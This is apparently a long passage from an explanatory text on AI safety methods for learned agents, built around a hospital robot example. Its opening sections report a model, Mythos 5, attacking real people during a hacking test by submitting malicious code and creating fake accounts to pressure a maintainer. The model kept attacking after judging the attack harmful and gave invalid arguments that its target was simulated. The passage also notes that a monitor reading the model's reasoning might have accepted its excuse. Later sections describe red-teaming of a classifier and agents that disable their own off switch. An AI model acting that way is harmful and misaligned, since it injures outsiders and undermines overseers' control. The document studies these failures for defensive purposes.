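Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen differently for different tasks, and because a language model graded the harm.

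### Judging an act and refraining from it

Labels can teach a model to recognise a harmful act without ensuring that it avoids the act. The clearest evidence comes from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, which gave several models a hacking exercise with access to the live internet. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it.

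During the exercise, the model had described the people it targeted as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. They took the model's summary of its work just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. For each version, they let the model continue in a simulation and separately asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

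With about four additions, the model's answers shifted towards calling the attack harmful and out of bounds, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than the facts about harm, though not reliably.

The experiment separates two faults that need different remedies. Given the original evidence, Mythos 5 usually failed to recognise the attack as harmful, which better labels or more clearly stated rules might correct. Given more evidence, it correctly answered that the attack was harmful but attacked anyway, so further training on questions about harm might improve only its answers. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they did not have enough information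 about its training to confirm this.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Among runs with an attack, the share in which the model's written reasoning mentioned harm ranged from 11% to 57%. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model, and every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

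In a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and Anthropic's later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 1% or less. The later Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it concluded that its tool results were fabricated.

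Developers who train a model on safety labels therefore need to measure its actions during long tasks as well as its answers about them. They can also use a separate filter to judge actions and block them, as auto mode does. The filter should not rely on the agent's account of the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, a monitor that read the model's reasoning would probably have accepted its excuse. A filter without access to that reasoning would still need information about which targets the exercise allowed, because Mythos 5 usually got the question wrong when given the original evidence.

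## Searching for hazards that no label covers

Collecting more of the same labels won't reveal a harm that labellers can't see or that designers never listed, so designers have to search for such harms separately. They can find some on paper before the system runs and some by trying to make it fail, but others appear only in use.

### Analysing hazards before collecting data

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) at MIT. It treats an accident as a failure of control, and analysts carry it out in four steps:

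1. List the losses that matter, such as a patient's injury or infection, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what. In the hospital, nurses order deliveries, the robot's software sends commands to its wheels, and its sensors report back.
3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, for instance because a sensor is faulty or doesn't exist.

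The third step uses four standard prompts. For the command "enter the ward", they might give these results:

| Prompt | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| The command doesn't come when someone needs it | The robot waits outside while a patient needs an urgent medicine |
| The command comes when it is unsafe | The robot enters with wheels contaminated in the isolation ward |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot enters before the cleaning station has finished with its wheels |
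| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The robot halts in the doorway and blocks a fire door |

The second row lists the hazard that the camera reviewers missed, and the analysts can find it before the robot makes its first delivery. The fourth step then shows that it could happen because no sensor on the robot detects whether its wheels are clean. The designers now know that labellers will need swab results as well as footage.

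But contamination appears in the table only because infection was on the list of losses. A team of robotics engineers might have listed only collisions and late deliveries, and the same four prompts would then probably have produced nothing about bacteria. Inviting an infection-control nurse to the first step is likely to help more than going through the prompts twice. Analysts also tend to consider the commands they expect, but a trained policy may use a command in a way nobody foresaw, such as parking against a door to keep people out of its way.

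Car engineers do similar work under ISO 21448, which sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. When a hazardous scenario is known, engineers can change the design or restrict where the car drives. To find unknown ones, they look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or a reflective road, that could make a working component behave dangerously. Glass doors could do the same to the hospital robot. Finding a hazardous scenario makes it known, but the car is no safer until someone fixes the problem. Nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown, so engineers have to judge indirectly whether they have searched enough.

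### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Once designers have a classifier, they can look for its misses directly, but random checks find very few. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost's *Beat the Machine* gives the example of a program that detects hate speech so that companies can keep their advertisements away from it. Fewer than one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the program classifies 95% of each kind of page correctly, a person would have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one that it missed, and would also find about 1,000 false alarms.

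Active learning methods often ask people to label the cases a model is least certain about. This reduces the labeling needed to find errors, but it misses *unknown unknowns*, cases where the model is confident but wrong. Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid online workers to find web pages that a classifier would misclassify. Workers earned one cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. Separate, trusted judges decided whether the classifier was wrong.

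The first version didn't work well, and the researchers changed it several times:

- Workers had to wait minutes or hours for the judges, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers began to show them the classifier's verdict immediately.
- Workers then submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were much easier to find than missed hate speech. The researchers made the two kinds of error into separate tasks.
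- A flat bonus paid as much for a borderline error as for a serious one. In the final version, the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

The researchers compared the result with the usual check, in which people inspect a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each range of classifier confidence. The hate speech classifier was wrong on 9% of the pages inspected this way and 27% of the pages that workers submitted. For a second classifier, for adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. The usual check mostly found near misses, but in a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been completely confident that an offensive page was harmless. These errors seemed to form patterns, which suggests that the classifier was missing whole types of page and not just a few oddities.

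The percentages don't account for how long workers spent finding each page, so they don't show which method takes less work per error. The workers were also rewarded only for finding hate speech or adult content, so someone who found a page that cheated pensioners out of their savings would have earned nothing.

#### Guiding the search through existing data

A program can also direct people to the parts of the designers' existing data that are most likely to contain missed hazards. It takes the cases that the model confidently rates as safe and groups those with similar features. A person checks a few cases from each group. The program then sends that person more cases from the groups where they found errors, and occasionally some from the other groups.

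Suppose the hospital keeps a wheel swab from each of 10,000 runs that its learned cost rates as safe, but can test only a few hundred. The robot went through the isolation ward in 500 of these runs and came out contaminated in 200 of those. A random test would find contamination 2% of the time. If the program groups the runs by route, it will find contamination in 40% of tests once it concentrates on the isolation ward. Grouping by speed and time of day might spread the contaminated runs evenly across the groups, so that the search does no better than random testing.

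*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines a program with paid workers. The program fits readable rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions, and the workers look for exceptions to those rules. In the hospital, one rule might be "if the robot touched nothing, the run was safe". A nurse could quickly object to that rule and might reveal a harm the labels don't cover, as long as the designers don't dismiss the objection because it falls outside their definition.

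### Attacking a classifier and retraining it

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to bring a classifier's misses close to zero. They used *adversarial training*, in which people look for inputs that fool a model and the developers retrain it on those inputs. The researchers, mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, chose a deliberately simple hazard. A language model read three sentences from a fan fiction story and wrote the next one, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which someone was injured.

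Even this needed a careful definition. A continuation was injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the first three sentences suggested. The injury had to begin by the end of the continuation and be at least as bad as a cut or bruise. Illness and death also counted.

Contractors labelled each continuation "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the researchers treated "unsure" as injurious in training. More than 100 people took part, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Most training examples had one labeller. Each test example had two, and a more trusted person settled any disagreement. The two labellers disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary test examples and 10.2% of those written to fool the classifier. Many of the examples that succeeded in fooling it were evidently borderline cases under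 the definition of injury.

#### How the searchers worked

The first classifier learned from 166,210 ordinary examples, about 10% of them injurious. Three rounds of attack followed.

In the first method, contractors wrote injurious passages by hand while watching the classifier's score, and could submit a passage once its score fell below 5%. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier still failed to flag.

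In the third round, contractors had a better tool, which highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that would lower the score most. A contractor could begin with an obvious stabbing and change it word by word until the classifier accepted it, as long as a reader would still recognise an injury.

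The three rounds added 18,910 training examples. The researchers removed an equal number of ordinary ones, so any improvement came from the kind of data rather than the amount.

The final tests used a very strict threshold, rejecting any continuation with a score above about 0.2%. This discarded roughly a quarter of harmless continuations, but the language model could write another each time, and readers liked the accepted continuations about as much as unfiltered ones. Rejecting a quarter of safe actions would be a more serious problem for a hospital robot.

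#### What changed and what did not

| | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in the ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| False alarms in the ordinary test | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a miss by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a miss with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Misses were so rare that an ordinary test with 100,033 examples could not distinguish the classifiers, but finding a miss took twice as long after retraining. The retrained classifiers also missed fewer of the passages that contractors had written to fool other versions. Passages that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses were probably old ones that the searches and retraining had not removed.

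The remaining failures seemed milder. In the worst sampled miss by the first classifier, one character tells another to look at his hand, and the continuation is "It's your only one!" In the worst sampled miss by the final classifier, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies he has died too. But this comparison is based on one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier.

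Search time also depends on who is searching. When Ziegler and colleagues used the tool themselves, they found worse failures than the contractors had, with direct descriptions of injury, partly because they tried different tricks. The contractors' 26 minutes per miss is therefore not a minimum. Even at that speed, one person could find about 18 misses in an eight-hour day.

Later classifiers have withstood much larger searches. Cunningham and colleagues reported that testers of Anthropic's production system found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. Like the contractors in the injury study, those testers were looking for a harm that the developers had already described. Under its definition, the injury classifier would be correct to accept a continuation in which a kidnapper locks an unhurt child in a cellar. The contractors therefore had no reason to submit one, and another year of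 searching would not have added kidnapping to the definition.

### Searching automatically in simulation

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to write the attacks. No program could reliably tell whether a passage contained an injury, and one that could do so better than the classifier should have replaced it. The researchers therefore rewarded passages on which two classifiers disagreed, but many of these were false alarms, and the passages were too similar to one another.

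In a simulator, designers can often write the test for failure as a formula. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, use such a formula to search for failures of a trained policy. Their program picks the conditions for a run, such as where the agent starts, and calculates the margin by which the run satisfied or broke the safety rule. A statistical model uses the results to predict the margin under untried conditions and how uncertain each prediction is. The program then tests the conditions expected to lower the smallest margin found so far by the most. When it finds a failure, it removes that region from the search and looks for others. Training on the failures then changes the policy around the points where it went wrong, with the aim of leaving its other behaviour unchanged.

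The program needs a precise safety rule. In one of their examples, a simulated lander must not tilt too far when it is close to the ground. If $h$ is its height in metres and $\theta$ its angle, which ranges from −1 to 0, a run fails if $h<5$ and $\theta<-0.5$ at the same moment. The program searches for the conditions that minimise

$$(h-5)+(\theta+0.5)$$

and the paper treats a negative value as a violation. At a height of 1 and an angle of −0.8, the value is −4.3, and the lander is indeed breaking the rule. But an upright lander at the same height scores −3.5, although it is safe. Rescaling the two terms, as the researchers do, changes which safe states the sum flags but can't remove the problem. Taking the larger of the two terms would, because it is negative only when both conditions hold. Even a rule with two conditions is therefore easy to translate wrongly, so designers should look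 at a sample of the reported failures before they train on them.

A hazard left out of a rule is harder to notice than one translated into it incorrectly. A search for runs in which the hospital robot comes within 30 centimetres of a person might find a dangerous combination of a blind corner, a late delivery and a parked bed. It would never find contamination, because the rule doesn't cover it. Adding contamination to the rule wouldn't be enough, because the simulator probably doesn't track bacteria either.

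If the learned cost is the test for failure, the search will find only runs that the cost already marks as unsafe, and unsafe runs that the cost misses will count as successes. A better use of the simulator is to generate unusual runs, as ReQueST does when it looks for novel behaviour, and show them to people from different parts of the hospital. The designers should ask these people what could go wrong in each run, because a yes-or-no question about collisions won't reveal other hazards.

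### Harms that come to light in use

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had roughly 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

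In November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited two events, which Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active closure on Route 101. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in every market.

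The crash figures could be right despite the ban, because a car that drives into a work zone and hits nobody isn't counted as an injury crash. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Designers who judged the cars by injury crashes alone couldn't tell these eleven incidents from uneventful rides. The comparison with human drivers may also leave out freeways, since Waymo used human crash rates on surface streets in an early 2026 version of its safety page.

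Waymo paused freeway rides in May, then filed a recall in June over more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some of the cars had driven past signs closing the ramps. By November the hazard had moved from unknown to known in the terms of ISO 21448, but the cars had kept entering closed lanes after freeway rides resumed. The latest recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a lasting remedy and keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

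Other hazards have also persisted after they were recognised. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are examining why Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, in most cases after the company said it had deployed a remedy. Designers should therefore track each known hazard separately and test each fix on the behaviour it was meant to change, because a fall in total crashes can't show that a car now stops for school buses.

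### Deciding when to stop looking

Incident reports can also help designers estimate how much they have yet to see. Suppose the hospital has sorted 400 reports into kinds, such as collisions with trolleys, blocked doors and spilled medicines, and 12 of these kinds have occurred exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next report will be of a new kind:

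$$\frac{N_1}{N}=\frac{12}{400}=3\%$$

Here $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen once and $N$ is the number of reports. To see why this works, suppose that a report picked at random from the 400 had arrived last. It would have been new only if none of the other 399 was of the same kind, which is true of 12 of the 400 reports. If the reports arrive in random order, the next one has about the same probability of being new.

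The hospital could use this estimate to decide when to stop supervising every run, for example once it falls below 1%. At 3%, stopping would be too early, because the hospital should expect about three new kinds in the next 100 reports. If the number of kinds seen once stayed at 12, the hospital would need more than 1,200 reports in total to get below 1%. The estimate is also rough. If another five kinds had occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation would give a 95% range of about 1% to 5%.

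The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Conditions stay the same.** A new wing or a retrained policy can introduce kinds of incident that the old reports could not contain. The count should restart after a major change.
- **Reports describe separate events.** The three Waymo cars on Route 101 entered the same closure. If a kind of incident had occurred only that night, counting each car would make it look like a kind seen three times. It would drop out of $N_1$ and make the estimate too low.
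- **The sorting is consistent.** If the hospital treats collisions outside the kitchen and beside the lift as different kinds, more kinds will have occurred only once and the estimate will rise. Designers should fix the categories before they count.
- **Someone recognises the harm and reports it.** The estimate concerns the next report, which may be very different from the next harmful event.

The last assumption matters most. Police officers and road workers can see a car in a closed lane, but they can't see bacteria on a wheel. If the robot had made 100 contaminated deliveries that no one recognised as harmful, in addition to the 400 reported incidents, one harmful event in five would be of a kind missing from the reports, but the estimate would still be 3%. The estimate also doesn't show whether a new kind of harm would be as minor as a scuffed wall or as serious as a death.

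Designers can test part of the reporting process by staging harmless incidents. They could leave the robot across a fire door for a minute, with a supervisor standing by, and see whether anyone reports it. If staff report only 6 of 20 incidents, the hospital should improve its reporting before relying on the estimate. To test for contamination, it could put harmless fluorescent powder on the isolation ward's floor and look for traces elsewhere under ultraviolet light, but only a team that already suspected the wheels of spreading contamination would think of doing this.

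## Acting safely where the labels say nothing

However carefully designers search for hazards, an agent will eventually meet one that no label covers. Uncertainty margins and filters help, but they depend on models that may all miss the same hazard. Other rules are meant to keep the agent safe even when nobody has described the harm. The agent can plan for the worst plausible outcome, ask for help, treat its reward as unreliable in new surroundings, or avoid changing its environment much.

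### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent with a huge collection of world-models, which here predict rewards as well as observations. The agent gives every model a starting probability, called its *prior weight*, and updates these probabilities as observations come in. Before acting, it takes models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen fraction $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

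Suppose the hospital robot can use its usual ramp or a goods lift that it has never tried.

| World-model | Probability | Value of the lift | Value of the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lift is fast | 60% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The lift is slow | 25% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The lift traps the robot | 12% | 0 | 0.7 |
| The lift traps the robot and the ramp is blocked | 3% | 0 | 0.2 |

With $\beta=0.8$, the robot needs to consider only the first two models. The lift is worth at least 0.8 under both, so the robot takes it. With $\beta=0.95$, the robot must also consider the third model, and it takes the ramp.

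An agent this cautious would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter add a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action for it. At each step the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

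In the first of their two main results, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

The second is about *unprecedented events*. An event is any condition that a program could check from the record of the agent's observations and actions, such as "the robot has entered a ward straight from the isolation ward". It is unprecedented until it first happens. The probability that the agent ever causes a given event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

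$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

Here $w_E$ is the prior weight of a doomsday model, a world-model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish this model from the true one. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps the doomsday model among those it considers. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

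The main advantage of this rule is that nobody has to write the event down, or even think of it. Cohen and Hutter's collection always includes models that fit every past observation and still predict disaster, while a few cost models fitted to the same labels may not.

#### What the guarantee demands

The agent has to be extremely cautious. If the event's prior weight $w_E$ is one in a thousand, limiting the probability of causing the event to 1% requires a $\beta$ of 99.999%. Complicated events usually have smaller prior weights, so they require an even higher $\beta$.

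The collection must also contain a correct model of the real environment, much as SABRE's candidates had to include the true safety function, and it needs a doomsday copy for every event that matters. Cohen and Hutter meet these conditions by including every program within certain limits on time and memory. No computer could update such a collection for a whole hospital, and they acknowledge that their agent is intractable except with very simple model classes. If designers used a handful of neural networks instead, the proof would no longer apply, because probably none of the networks would predict that reward stops when the robot moves from the isolation ward to another ward.

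The rule discourages unprecedented events, whether beneficial or harmful. It also stops protecting against an event once it has happened. Staff sometimes took the short cut through the isolation ward, so the theorem would not keep the robot from taking it again.

The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter also argue, informally, that people often overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit these.

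### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid reasoning over all possible worlds. In each round $t$, their agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, if none has happened before. The probability of getting through all $T$ rounds is the product

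$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

A good average is therefore not enough, because an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues require the gap between the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's to shrink to zero as $T$ grows. The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

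#### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Without further assumptions, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action. An answer in one section gives no information about the other sections.

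Suppose there are 10,000 equally common sections and two possible actions, and the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over a million rounds, the agent asks 1,000 questions, which cover at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest and is wrong about half the time, or roughly 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{40{,}000}\right)^{450{,}000}\approx 0.001\%$$

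Each mistake is almost harmless on its own, but there are far too many of them.

#### When errors and questions both become rare

The agent can do much better under two conditions. The first is *local generalisation*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

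for some constant $L$. Using advice from situation $x'$ in situation $x$ can therefore change the risk only in proportion to the distance between them.

The second condition is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. A standard measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the family allows every combination of answers. Rules of the form "safe below some speed limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule classifies 0.5 metres per second as unsafe and 1.0 as safe. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not concentrated too heavily in a few places. If an adversary chooses the situations freely, the proof uses a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.

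The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and occasionally queries the mentor at random to update the weights. It also queries the mentor before taking an action if the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended that action. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. As the number of rounds grows, both the agent's extra risk and the share of rounds with a query shrink to zero.

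However, the agent is only as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor that is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to earning high reward in an environment where some actions are irreversible. Its example is a choice between two untried actions, one leading to permanent high reward ("Heaven") and the other to permanent low reward ("Hell"). The agent can't safely learn which is which by trying one, but it can ask a mentor who knows.

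They also criticise performance guarantees that compare agent and mentor only from the agent's current position, and they count Cohen and Hutter's among these. An agent already in Hell would satisfy such a guarantee, because a mentor in the same place could do no better. Their own guarantee compares an agent and a mentor that both start from the same initial state.

The agent can need to ask a very large number of questions. Leaving aside constants and smaller terms, the upper bound on the share of rounds in which it asks one is $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. After a million rounds, the bound is about 3% with one feature and 53% with ten. With ten features, it takes $10^{44}$ rounds to fall to 1%. A real agent might need fewer questions than the bound allows, but the theory does not guarantee this.

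#### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

Local generalisation, like LoBiSaRL's smoothness assumption, seems doubtful at the door of the isolation ward. Plaut and colleagues answer a similar objection with the example of spots on an X-ray. If cancer risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a suitable description should treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as dissimilar. The agent needs only a detector that measures how far a situation is from earlier ones, not the description itself. But the detector has to respond to whatever makes the new situation dangerous.

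In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. The researchers let the agent ask a second, better-trained agent for help, and ran each method on 1,000 versions of the game.

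Help improved performance with every method, but it often came too late. Agents that asked when uncertain about their next action mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, and about as well as using an anomaly detector.

To find out why, the researchers trained programs on the test games to decide when the agent should ask. A program given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A program given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. The agent had apparently learned to ignore the coin, because running right had always been enough. A delivery robot could learn to ignore warning signs in the same way, and its uncertainty would then not indicate when it should ask.

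### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with certain environments in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that an agent treat the written reward only as evidence of what the designers want in those environments.

Their example is a robot whose designer expects it to encounter only grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. After training, the robot encounters lava, which the designer never considered. Her reward therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that optimizes that reward as written may drive into it.

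Suppose the true reward of a route is $w^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ counts features such as steps on grass and $w$ gives the value of each. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in training. Given the written reward $\tilde w$ and the training environment $\tilde M$, the probability of each possible $w$ is

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{e^{\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

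Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count that the written reward produces in training, $P(w)$ is the prior, $\tilde Z(w)$ adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. With no lava in training, lava's feature count is always zero, so its weight in $w$ has no effect on $w^\top\tilde\phi$ or $\tilde Z(w)$. The robot learns a lot about grass but remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

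Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes four steps, all on lava, and the detour takes eight steps on dirt. Lava might add −10, 0 or +10 points per step, with equal probability. The direct route is then worth −44, −4 or +36. Its average, −4, is better than the detour's −8, so a robot that maximises the average crosses the lava. A risk-averse robot compares the worst cases, −44 and −8, and takes the detour.

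#### The reference point

Worst-case planning needs a baseline to compare each route with. If the designers redefine the features so that one action scores zero on all of them, the robot will choose that action unless another is better under every plausible $w$. But the choice of zero is usually arbitrary. Designers can measure everything relative to the robot's starting position, so that a very uncertain robot tends to stay put. In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing routes with typical behaviour in training. They suspect this worked because the test maps resembled the training maps.

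#### Results and limits

In the main tests, 5% of the map was lava. The robot avoided it reliably when one of its features identified lava. The method also worked well without that feature, when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every patch into grass, dirt or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target and discarded the information that made lava look new.

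A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things it didn't expect, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question. Their method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and it uses a very simple model of designers' errors.

Another limit, more important for the hospital, is that the method assumes the written reward is correct for the training environment, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. If that environment included the isolation ward and the reward favoured going through it, the robot would treat the reward as evidence that the designers approved of that route.

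### Penalising side effects

Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to avoid unnecessary disruption without being given a list of everything it might disrupt. An agent crossing a room should walk round a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would forbid breaking either, so they instead subtract a penalty for disruption from the reward, which a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh.

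Their penalty, *relative reachability*, is the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach other states, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. Averaging over states makes the penalty grow with the damage. A penalty based only on whether the agent could restore the baseline would reach the same maximum for breaking one vase or a hundred.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise the idea as *attainable utility preservation*. Designers give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards $R_i$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward of kind $i$ that the agent could expect to collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

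$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose three auxiliary rewards are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner would change them to 4, 10 and 11, a total change of 7 out of 30. With $\lambda=0.67$, the penalty is about 0.16, so the agent will go round the crate if the detour costs less than that.

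The auxiliary rewards do not have to be related to the hazard. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to prevent the agent from pushing the crate into a corner. An act that traps a crate or breaks equipment affects many possible goals, probably including the unknown correct one.

#### Why the baseline matters

Turner and colleagues tested several agents in small grid worlds. The agents should not trap a crate, bump into a person, disable their own off switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt that will break it, or stop a pallet that is already moving.

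| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
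| Attainable utility, compared with doing nothing at this step | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to stop changes that others began. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, it takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. An agent that compares the world with one in which it never acted may save a vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back where it will break.

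Comparing one step at a time removes both incentives but can miss delayed harm, so the agent must also predict what would happen over the following steps. The agent in the table's last row had a perfect model for making these predictions, and a version without one failed the off-switch test. Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline. On a winding road, a car that did nothing would crash and spill any coffee inside it, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving.

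The table doesn't show that attainable utility is a better measure than relative reachability. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalized increases as well as decreases. Krakovna and colleagues found that both measures worked well with the step-by-step baseline.

#### Small changes that do harm and large changes that do good

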